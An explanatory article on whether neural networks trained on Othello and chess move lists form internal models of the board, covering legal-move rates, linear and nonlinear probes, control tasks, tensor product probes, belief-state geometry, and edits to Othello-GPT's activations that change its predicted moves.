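# Matching a neural network's internals to a human-readable model of its domain, and testing the match

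## What is being matched, and the Othello test case

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Some networks learn only from records of a domain, such as lists of moves in board games, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. After enough training, such a network can continue a game with moves that are almost always legal. Its outputs alone do not reveal how it does this. The network computes each prediction from the preceding moves through thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

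People describe a game with an explicit domain model, which researchers often call a world model. It consists of the possible positions, the moves allowed in each, and how each move changes the position. The position at a given moment is the domain state. Some research on the inner workings of neural networks tries to link activations to domain states, and to check whether the link is real or an artefact of the method that produced it.

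### Two routes from the same moves

A rule engine for a board game replays the moves to obtain the board, then applies the rules to the board to list the legal next moves. A trained network starts from the same moves and ends with a forecast of the next one. Kenneth Li set the two side by side in a 2023 essay, The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*:

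- rule engine: moves → board → legal moves
- network: moves → activations → predicted moves

The two routes start from the same input and, in a well-trained network, reach nearly the same output. Li asks whether their intermediate stages also correspond.

Even if a network's inputs and outputs match those of the human-readable model, its internal computation may not. The network might predict legal moves from surface statistics, a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the records. For example, it could exploit how common some openings are, or the tendency of corner squares' names to appear late in a game. Alternatively, its activations might represent the board in some form, and later stages might compute the prediction from that representation. The difference matters in practice because a network that relies on spurious correlations may fail on data unlike its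 training data.

In a game like Othello, the moves determine the exact state at every moment, so an experimenter can check a claim about the activations against the true state for millions of positions without human labelling. Two games that reach the same board with the same player to move also have the same legal continuations, whatever happened before. The Gradient essay therefore describes the board as a "sufficient statistic" of the move list, a summary that loses nothing relevant to the prediction. A network could keep only the board and discard the history, though its training doesn't require this. For ordinary text, nobody can write down the full state that a sentence depends on, so an experimenter has no complete record to check the activations against.

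An earlier study of chess relied on behaviour alone. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer language model from scratch on 200,000 games written as pairs of squares, where "f1b5" means that whatever piece is on f1 moves to b5. They then gave the network the start of an unseen game plus a single starting square, and had it predict where the piece on that square would land. If a bishop is on f1 and the network predicts g1, it has apparently lost track of which piece is there. Over 1,000 test positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game, the predicted square was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player actually moved next, and 91.9% for other movable pieces. A variant that was also trained with occasional piece-type letters could name a square holding a piece of a given type in 99.6% to 100% of cases.

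These results are strong, but when Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) took as many of the network's top choices as there were legal squares, only about 86% of them were legal. They attributed this to training on real games, which contain sensible moves rather than all legal ones. The approach is still in use. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses chess state tracking in a benchmark of ten million games for comparing network architectures. The 2021 study inferred from the network's predictions that it tracked the board, but did not look for the board in the activations. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked for it there, using the simpler game of Othello.

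### Othello in one small position

Two players, Black and White, play on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that an unbroken line of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every disc outflanked in this way. Lines can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and one move can flip discs along several lines. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn, so the domain state must include the side to move as well as the board. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

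Li and colleagues name squares with a letter for the row and a number for the column, so C4 lies directly below B4 (tournament notation does the opposite). In their layout the game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first and can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4. Suppose Black plays E3. The white disc on E4 now lies between two black ones and turns black. White replies at D3, which traps D4 against D5, and D4 turns white. The middle of the board then looks like this, with Black to move:

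| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | | | | | |
| D | | white | white | white | |
| E | | black | black | black | |

Black has five legal moves, C2 through C6. C4, for instance, traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4. Changing only the disc on D4 to black makes C4 illegal, because a move there no longer traps anything. It also makes D2 and D6 legal, because each now traps a white disc against D4. The other four original moves stay legal.

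The record of this game lists the two moves, E3 and D3, but not the flips on E4 and D4. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, which can only be worked out from the whole sequence.

### The network and its training data

Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues built, is a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start out occupied). The network looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list. At each position in the list, this vector becomes the start of a running vector, called the residual stream, which passes through eight layers. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it to the stream. One part of the layer, attention, uses only the vectors at the current move and earlier ones. The other part works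 on each position separately. After the eighth layer, a linear classifier turns the vector at the latest move into a score for each of the 60 squares, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next move.

After 20 moves, the layers have produced an 8-by-20 grid of vectors. An experimenter can try to read the board from any of these vectors, or overwrite one mid-computation and let the remaining layers finish from the altered values. The 512 numbers in each vector have no roles fixed in advance, so none is reserved for a particular square such as A1.

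The network is trained only to predict the next move in the recorded games. It is never given a board, the rules, or the geometry of the squares, so it would have to learn from the games that C4 lies below B4. Because the vocabulary has no token for a forfeited turn, counting moves is not always enough to tell whose turn it is.

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on two kinds of data. The championship set has about 140,000 expert games from two online archives, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other, and they used four fifths of these for training. The synthetic set has 20 million training games and 3.8 million validation games, all made of random legal moves. Unlike the championship games, which were played to win, the synthetic games reflect no strategy, so the copy trained on them has little to learn except which moves are legal.

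### How often the moves are legal, and what that rules out

Li and colleagues measured legality by checking the network's top-ranked prediction at each move of the validation games against the rules. An untrained copy with random weights chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games and 0.01% for the copy trained on synthetic games.

The gap between the two trained copies has at least two possible causes that the comparison cannot separate. The championship copy trained on less than a hundredth as many games, and those games cover only the positions that strong players steer towards. The measure is also lenient, like the headline figure for chess, because it counts only the top-ranked move. A network could pass it and still rank some illegal squares above legal ones lower in its list.

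Othello has far too many possible games for a network to store them all, but Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the synthetic copy had simply stored its training games. They trained a fresh copy on 20 million new synthetic games in which Black never opens at C5, which removes a quarter of the tree of possible games. This copy had an error rate of 0.02% on test sequences that were not in its training data. Even if every error fell in games that open at C5, and those games made up only a quarter of the test, the error rate for them would still be about 0.08%.

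This rules out recall of whole transcripts, but the test boards may still have appeared in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board. A game that opens at E3, for example, may later reach the same board as one that opened at C5. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the network receives only moves, so the same board reached by different moves is a different input. The network could also pass the test by using rules of thumb about move sequences, without storing games or representing the board. Researchers still disagree about how much evidence legal play alone gives for a domain model.

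### The correspondence, defined

A firmer answer requires defining what it would mean for the middle stages to match. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a match in general terms as a structure-preserving mapping between the relevant parts of an internal model and its target. The mapping need not be one-to-one, and it has to preserve only the relations that matter for the property in question, which here is the set of legal moves. Othello-GPT may therefore carry information besides the board, and many activation vectors may represent the same board.

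For a game the idea can be made exact. Let s be a domain state, that is, a board together with the side to move. Let next(s, a) be the state that the rules produce from s after move a, and legal(s) the set of moves that they allow in s. Let hₜ be the network's activations after t moves, and out(h) the prediction that the remaining layers compute from activations h. A correspondence consists of two functions. The decoder D takes activations and returns a state. The editor E takes activations and a target state s′ and returns altered activations. Together they should meet three conditions:

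- Decoding: D(hₜ) = sₜ. After any legal sequence of moves, the decoder returns the true state.
- Editing: out(E(hₜ, s′)) is the prediction proper to s′. For the synthetic copy of Othello-GPT, the favoured moves should be those in legal(s′), although the move list still implies sₜ.
- Updating: D(hₜ₊₁) = next(D(hₜ), aₜ₊₁). When a move arrives, the decoded state changes as the rules prescribe.

No real network meets these exactly, and experiments report how often each one fails.

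In the small position above, the decoder should return three white discs in row D and three black discs in row E. If the editor then changes the disc on D4 to black, the probability of C4 should fall sharply and the probabilities of D2 and D6 should rise. No legal game reaches the edited board, because every two-move opening leaves three discs of each colour. A network that only matched stored move sequences would therefore have no sequence that fits this board.

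Each of the three conditions requires its own evidence. Legal-move rates compare only the ends of the two routes, so they test none of the conditions directly. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the state from the frozen network's activations, test the decoding condition. State edits, which alter the activations so that they represent a different state, test the editing condition. Freeborn warns against conflating the two methods, because a successful probe shows that information about the board is present, while an edit that shifts the predictions in the right direction is evidence that the network uses that information. Li and colleagues report success with both methods on Othello-GPT.

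The updating condition is harder to test. If decoding were perfect, the condition would hold automatically in ordinary games, because the true states obey the rules. It becomes a separate requirement when the represented state differs from the true one, as it does after an edit. If play continues from an edited board, the decoded state should develop from s′ rather than from the real game. This is hard for a transformer, because it computes the vector for a new move from that move and the vectors at all earlier moves, and an edit at a single position leaves most of those vectors unchanged. Finding the components that compute the flips gives more direct evidence on updating.

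The definition also has to require that the decoder D be simple. Since the moves determine the board, a decoder powerful enough to replay the game could meet the decoding condition on any activations that preserve the move list, even those of an untrained network. Its success would then reflect its own computation rather than the network's. The early results on Othello-GPT depended heavily on how simple the decoder was.

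## Decoding the domain's state from the activations

### How to train and test a probe

To test whether the contents of square C4 can be predicted from Othello-GPT's activations, an experimenter runs the frozen network on recorded games and saves the vector of 512 numbers after a chosen layer at each move. A rule engine replays the same games and labels each vector with the correct state of C4 at that move, which is empty, black or white. The experimenter then trains a probe to predict the label from the vector.

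Li and colleagues trained two kinds. With h for the vector, the linear probe is

p(h) = softmax(W h)

where W is a table of learned weights with three rows of 512 numbers, one row for each label. Multiplying a row by h, number by number, and adding up the products gives the score for that label. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that sum to one, and training adjusts W to raise the probability of the correct label. A linear probe can do nothing except weigh the 512 numbers against each other, so the boundary it draws between any two labels is always flat.

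The two-layer probe is

p(h) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h))

Here W₂ produces a list of intermediate scores, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into the three final scores. The ReLU step lets the boundary bend, so this probe can respond to combinations of facts that no weighted sum can express.

Each probe decodes one square, so decoding the whole board at one layer takes 64 probes. If the probes are linear, they have 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights in total.

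Li and colleagues trained the probes on four fifths of the labelled vectors and measured the errors on the rest. They split the vectors at random rather than by game, so a test position may come from the same game as a training position and share most of its board. This overlap could make the probes seem slightly more accurate than they are, but it probably matters little, because later researchers who tested on separate games found much the same accuracy for two-layer probes.

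### What Li and colleagues found, layer by layer

The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes labelled wrongly after each of the eight layers.| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Two-layer, untrained | Two-layer, championship | Two-layer, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
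| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, and training the network reduced it by only a few percentage points. The two-layer probes did far better on the trained networks. On the copy trained on synthetic games, their error fell over the first seven layers to 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. It rose again after the eighth layer, where the vector is used only to compute scores for the next move. On the untrained network, the two-layer probes got about 26% of squares wrong, almost as many as the linear probes.

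A probe can decode part of the board even from the untrained network's activations, because they preserve some information about the moves. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its name appears in the move list, and Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the input can express this. A disc's colour is harder to decode because it depends on every flip after the disc was placed.

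From the gap between the two probes, Li and colleagues concluded that if Othello-GPT represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form.

### Asking for "mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same synthetic-game network using the labels mine, yours and empty instead of black, white and empty. "Mine" means a disc of the player whose turn it is. They trained the probes on up to 3.5 million games, though about 100,000 examples were enough in practice, and tested them on 1,000 held-out games.

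With the old labels, their linear probes stayed near 75% accuracy, in line with Li and colleagues' result. With the new labels, the linear probes scored 90.9% at the earliest point tested and 99.6% near the end of the network. The best two-layer probe trained on black-and-white labels scored 98.7%. At 99.6% accuracy, a probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards.

The network was the same in both experiments, and so was the form of the probe. The difference comes from how the two sets of labels relate to each other. For an occupied square there are four cases:

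| Player to move | Whose disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

The disc is white when exactly one of two statements holds: "the disc is mine" and "Black is to move". Logicians call this relation an exclusive-or, and no flat boundary can reproduce it. To see why, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let b be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Suppose the activations hold m and b along two separate directions. The linear probe's score for black minus its score for white then has the form αm + βb + γ, with fixed numbers α, β and γ. It should be positive in the two black cases and negative in the two white ones:

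- black: α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0
- white: α − β + γ < 0 and −α + β + γ < 0

Adding the two conditions for black gives 2γ > 0, and adding the two for white gives 2γ < 0. These cannot both hold, so the probe gets at least one of the four cases wrong whatever its weights are.

A two-layer probe needs only two intermediate numbers to compute the colour. The sum ReLU(m + b) + ReLU(−m − b) is 2 when m and b agree and 0 when they differ, so comparing it with 1 gives the colour. A probe that distinguishes "mine" from "yours" can be simpler still, because it only has to read off m.

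The relative labels lose no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert them back to colours with the table above. Counting the moves shows whose turn it is, unless a player has forfeited a turn. The whole decoder is therefore a linear map followed by one fixed rule that a person can write down.

Relative labels suit the task that Othello-GPT learned. The legality rule is the same for both players when it is stated as "trap the opponent's discs between two of mine", whereas a version stated in terms of black and white needs one clause for each player. This is a plausible reason for the network to organise its activations this way, though the probe results do not establish it. A drawback of relative labels is that when the turn changes, every disc already on the board changes its label unless it was just flipped. In the small position from the previous section, Black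 is to move, so the white disc on D4 is "yours" and the black disc on E4 is "mine". Black plays C4 and flips D4. It is now White's turn, so D4, which has become black, is still "yours", while E4, which was not flipped, has changed from "mine" to "yours".

The match between a network and a domain model can therefore look simple or complex depending on the vocabulary people use to write the model. The two vocabularies describe the same boards, but the representation looks linear in one and nonlinear in the other. A poor score for a simple probe may mean only that the experimenter chose awkward labels. A good score can also mislead, because a researcher who tries enough vocabularies may find one that fits by luck or through a shortcut. This is one reason probing needs controls.

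### Controls for a probe that does the work itself

The simplest control is the untrained network already in the table. If a two-layer probe could compute the board by itself from any trace of the moves, it should also succeed on random weights, and it does not. However, random layers may scramble the order of the moves so badly that no small probe could use them. The probe could then do better on a trained network merely because that network preserves the moves more clearly, even if it does not represent the board.

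This baseline also varies between studies. Li and colleagues found that linear probes on networks with random weights were 71% to 73% accurate, but Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. In the latter's table, guessing each square's most common label at each move number, without looking at any activations, is right 61.8% of the time. A trained probe that does worse than this guess probably reflects its own set-up more than the untrained network's contents, so the lower baseline exaggerates the effect of training the network.

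Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that keeps the trained network and changes the labels. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict parts of speech such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to the structure of language, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

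The linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's score is weaker evidence about ELMo, despite the similar accuracy on real tags, because the probe can memorise random tags almost as well as it can learn real ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units kept accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Penalising large weights or training on fewer examples could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably help.

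Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify the word itself from that layer.

Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probes. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag creates a task unlike natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has a single tag in the control. The best model for such a task just memorises each word's tag, so the control measures one particular weakness of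 a probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) presents an alternative that needs less tuning. It measures the length of code that someone with the activations would need to reconstruct the labels. A probe that reaches high accuracy only through a complicated rule gets a long code, so the measure reflects the rule's complexity as well as the probe's accuracy.

Control tasks need adapting for Othello because the colour of a square depends on the whole sequence of moves, not on one token. The control labels have to match whatever shortcut a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from outside games. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from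 position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers it examines beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

In Othello the move number is one such shortcut, since early boards are mostly empty. Which player placed each disc is a better one. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far these shortcuts go by training classifiers on summaries of the moves, with no access to the network. Given only the move number and the square, they were right 62% of the time, in agreement with the frequency guess of Nanda and colleagues. Given also who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but no information about flips, they reached 80%. Garg calls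 this a floor, and rescales a probe's accuracy as

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling here is 1, because the moves determine the board. The result is the share of the remaining distance that the probe covers.

The linear black-and-white probe, at 74%, falls below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. A two-layer probe for the same labels reached 89% and covered 45% of the distance. With relative labels, the linear probe reached 99% and covered 92%, from a floor of 81%. This is the strongest control on the Othello result because it removes the part of the board that anyone could read from the move list and shows that the flips can be decoded as well. Garg is a single independent author, and he trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier studies, which may have lowered the probes' scores. He also notes that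 a summary that approximated the flips by rule of thumb would raise the floor.

The remaining control is to limit the size of the probe, and how strict the limit should be depends on the question. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. For Othello, that question has a trivial answer, because the move list already determines the board. Only a weak probe can show whether the network has computed the board. If nothing limits the decoder, theory shows that a match provides almost no evidence.

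### What a probe score leaves open

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limits of probing. The most important is that a probe may score high on a property that the network's predictions don't depend on, because the probe is trained without regard to what the network does next with the activations.

Belinkov describes experiments in which probes decoded properties that the network made little or no use of. In one, he and two colleagues built training sets where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to decode it from the resulting networks. In another, Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property from a language model's activations did not always hurt the predictions much, even when probes had decoded that property well. Giulianelli and colleagues got a more encouraging result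 when they altered activations so that a probe could decode the grammatical number of a subject more clearly. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

Nanda and colleagues found a sign of the same gap in Othello-GPT with the probes alone. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top choices were all legal moves. If the network always derived the moves from the board, the board should be readable at an earlier layer. From about the middle of the game onward, the legal moves sometimes came first, and more often as the game went on. They suggest that when few squares are empty, a simpler computation may be enough to find the legal moves. So the network may not use the decoded board for every prediction, even when the probes read it correctly at some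 layer.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. A network can have a property even when a probe for it scores low, though researchers have often assumed otherwise. The linear black-and-white probes scored low, but changing the labels was enough to recover almost every square.

Belinkov also points out that the experimenter has to name the property in advance. A probe for discs will never reveal that the network tracks something else, such as which regions of the board are nearly full. Experimenters can choose properties from a complete domain model when they study games, but for language the choice depends on what annotated data exist. Several later studies of Othello and other domains try to rely less on labels chosen square by square.

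### Comparing networks with each other

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, use no board labels. They object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not reveal how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello moves, starting some copies from scratch and others from versions pretrained on language. After training on the full synthetic set, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on language often made the results worse.

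Yuan and Søgaard compared what two models had learned by looking for a linear map between the vectors from their final hidden layers. In the supervised version, they fitted the map to pairs of vectors for the same move of the same game. The unsupervised version used no pairs and matched the two sets of vectors by their overall shape. They then measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction after mapping. Similarity ranged from 69.2% to 97.2% across pairs of models. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

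The alignment is good evidence that different networks represent Othello games in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they share a representation of the board. All the models received the same moves, so two networks that merely stored the move list in similar ways could also align. The copies in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. On the synthetic set, models trained from scratch on that many games still chose illegal moves between 23.7% and 37.8% of the time, so models with this much training could be very similar without having fully learned the rules. The result extends the Othello experiments well beyond one small network, but the decoding condition concerns agreement with the true board, which the labelled probes test more directly.

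### Structure shared between squares

A set of linear probes has a different limitation. Its 192 directions in the activations, one for each pairing of a square with a label, are separate, and the set doesn't record that C4 is next to C5 or that "mine" on C4 is related to "mine" on C5. A person's model of the board includes both kinds of structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduces a probe that has to use both.

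Their probe learns one vector r for each of the 64 squares, one vector f for each of the three labels, and a linear map M that turns the activations h into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀, where B = M(h)

The "mine" vector is the same for every square, and the C4 vector is the same for every label. Only B, which records which label goes with which square, changes from position to position. This way of combining two kinds of vectors is called a tensor product representation. Paul Smolensky proposed it in 1990 as a way for neural networks to encode symbolic structure.

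With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, the tensor product probe decoded the board from the activations after layer 7 with 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 weights, 57.5% as many as the ordinary linear probes. Compression alone does not explain this, because accuracy dropped to 85% when Lee and colleagues shrank the linear probes to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and labels. With that method, getting back to 99% took about 1.5 times as many weights as the tensor product probe has.

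The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which neither the network nor the probe receives as input. For each square, Lee and colleagues selected the nearest vectors, taking as many as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of those vectors belonged to true neighbours, and most of the others lay in the same row, column or diagonal. To test whether the probe's design or the statistics of the game could produce this pattern without Othello-GPT, they trained two comparison probes. One learned from boards with randomly coloured squares, and the other from realistic boards with a random code in place of the network's activations. Both reached 99% accuracy on their own data, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them from the real probe. In the probe of Othello-GPT, the distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar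 their vectors were, compared with 24% with the random code and 3% with random boards. Realistic games alone therefore produce some of the geometry, but less than half as much as the network's activations do.

With 64 numbers per square, Lee and colleagues' probe is just another way of writing the linear probes, so the main question is how well the compressed version works. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes with separate vectors for squares and labels. The method requires the experimenter to know beforehand what structure to look for.

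### A geometry predicted in advance

In all of these experiments, someone had to guess a good description of the state. For some data sources, theory supplies the description before anyone looks at the activations. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests such a prediction on the Mess3 process, a source with three hidden states. At each step the source emits a symbol and may switch state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols, so even someone who knows the process exactly can only assign a probability to each hidden state. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state.

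Each new symbol changes the belief by a fixed rule. Let b(i) be the current probability of state i, and T(i, j, x) the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j, x) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Because they sum to one, every belief is a point in a triangle. Applying the rule to all possible sequences of symbols gives the full set of beliefs that an observer can reach, and for the Mess3 process this set is an intricate fractal.

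The prediction is that a transformer trained only to forecast the next symbol will arrange its activations in the same pattern. The experimenters recorded the residual stream at every position for all inputs and looked for a linear projection onto the triangle. The projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal. A linear map can stretch, rotate or flatten a cloud of points, but it cannot easily turn an unrelated cloud into a detailed fractal, so the match is stronger evidence than a high score on three labels.

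The idea applies to Othello only in a degenerate form, because a list of moves determines the board and an ideal observer therefore always assigns all probability to a single state. The theory then implies that a good predictor should distinguish positions with different legal continuations. It does not by itself imply that the network will store the position square by square, or as "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues mention 2026 work by Adam Shai and colleagues that might help extend the theory this far. It finds that transformers can learn separate representations of the separate hidden variables behind their data. If a theory correctly predicted the terms in which a network represents a given domain, experimenters would have much less freedom to fit those terms afterwards.

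## Editing the activations to represent a different state

A probe can decode a board from the network's activations, but this does not show that the network uses that board. To test whether it does, experimenters edit the activations until the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the network's predicted moves are legal on the new board. The input moves stay the same, so any change in the predictions must come from the edit.

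### Following the probe's gradient

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT one square at a time. The small position from the first section has white discs on D3, D4 and D5 and black discs on E3, E4 and E5, with Black to move. To turn D4 black, we would first run the network as usual on the two recorded moves, up to a chosen layer. The probes would then read the true board B from h, the vector of 512 numbers at the latest move in that layer. The target board B′ differs from B only in the colour of D4.

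Where training adjusts a probe's weights, the edit keeps them fixed and adjusts h, so that the probe's output comes closer to the target board. One step is

h ← h − α ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h

Here p(h) is the probe's output, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the probe gives the target labels a high probability. The derivative measures how fast the loss rises as each of the 512 numbers increases, so subtracting it lowers the loss. α sets the step size. After enough steps, the probe classifies D4 as holding a black disc.

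The same 512 numbers represent all 64 squares, so an edit aimed at D4 may also change how other squares are represented. Li and colleagues tried penalizing these changes, but it did not clearly help.

Later layers can undo a single edit because their attention also draws on the vectors at earlier moves, which still come from the original game. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after layer 5, and the probe again decoded the old disc from the output of layer 6. They therefore edit the vector, run one layer, edit the result, and continue this way to the last layer. In the example, the new disc persisted after a few rounds.

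Starting the edits too early alters vectors that do not yet represent the board reliably, while starting too late leaves too few layers to compute new moves. In the main experiment, starting at layer 4, and so editing five layers, gave the best scores.

### Adding one direction

The linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" allow a simpler edit, because each row of their weights is a direction in the space of activations. Nanda and colleagues add a multiple of the direction for the chosen square and label to the residual stream:

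h ← h + α v

Black is to move in the example, so turning D4 black means setting v to the "mine" direction for D4. Adding the "empty" direction instead erases the disc.

The two methods are closely related. For a linear probe with one row w for each label, a gradient step adds

α (w_target − Σ p_c w_c)

where the sum runs over the three labels c and p_c is the probability that the probe currently gives to each. If the probe is almost certain of the old label, the step adds the target label's row and subtracts the old one's. Nanda and colleagues' edit keeps only the added row, with no need to recompute a gradient.

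They too had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that this may be because later layers still use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or because the network repairs its computation after a disturbance, as other researchers have observed in language models.

### Scoring an edit

Li and colleagues score an edit by comparing the N legal moves on the edited board with the N squares that the network ranks highest. The error is the number of illegal squares among those the network ranks highest (false positives) plus the number of legal squares missing from them (false negatives).

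With D4 black, six moves are legal (C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6), so N is 6. Three possible outcomes are:

| Network's top six | False positives | False negatives | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, C3, C5, C6, D2, D6 | none | none | 0 |
| C2, C3, C4, C5, C6, D2 | C4 | D6 | 2 |
| C2, C3, C4, C5, C6, F4 | C4, F4 | D2, D6 | 4 |

An edit that has no effect in this position typically gives an error of 4. The five moves that were legal on the original board stay in the top six, and an illegal square takes the remaining place. Checking only the top-ranked move would miss this failure, because four of the five original moves are still legal on the edited board. Across the benchmark, an edit changed the legality of only 2.12 squares on average.

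Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The average error was 0.12 on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the null baseline, which scores the unedited network's predictions against the edited board. The error counts both false positives and false negatives. The network's list and the correct list are equally long, so every false positive comes with a false negative and the smallest possible error above zero is 2. Therefore, at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones had no error.

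Nanda and colleagues compared both edits on 1,000 cases and added a test in which they erased a disc:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simple addition works at least as well as the gradient method. This result is stronger evidence for the relative labels than probe accuracy alone, because the same directions that decode the board can be used to change the model's representation of it.

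Edits also reduced the average error in positions after move 30, from 1.99 to 0.11, although the network sometimes computes the legal moves there at an earlier layer than the full board. So late-game predictions still respond to the represented board, even if the network also has a shortcut.

### Boards that no game can reach

If the edited board is reachable, the edit could succeed by moving h close to a vector that some other game produces. The later layers might then need only stored associations between such vectors and moves. No game produces such a vector for an unreachable board, so an edit can succeed there only if the later layers combine the states of individual squares in a way that carries over to new arrangements.

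The low error on unreachable boards is therefore some of the best evidence that Othello-GPT has learned more than a catalogue of positions. The reachable and unreachable sets contain different positions, so the result does not mean that unreachable boards are easier. The sets may also be less clearly separated than their names suggest. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, note that in Li and colleagues' code a board need not be reachable once a disc has changed colour. When they trained their own Othello network and scored reachable and unreachable targets separately, edits succeeded on both.

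### Where in the network edits work

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, changed the whole represented board in one edit. They chose two possible next moves from a given position and ran the network on the second. They then altered its activations after a single layer to represent the board that the first move would have produced. If the network uses the represented board, its scores for the following move should resemble those it gives after the first move. They measured how closely the scores matched over 50 games.

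The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two of the eight layers, although linear probes there still decoded 99.5% of squares correctly. The network seems to no longer use its representation of the board at that depth.

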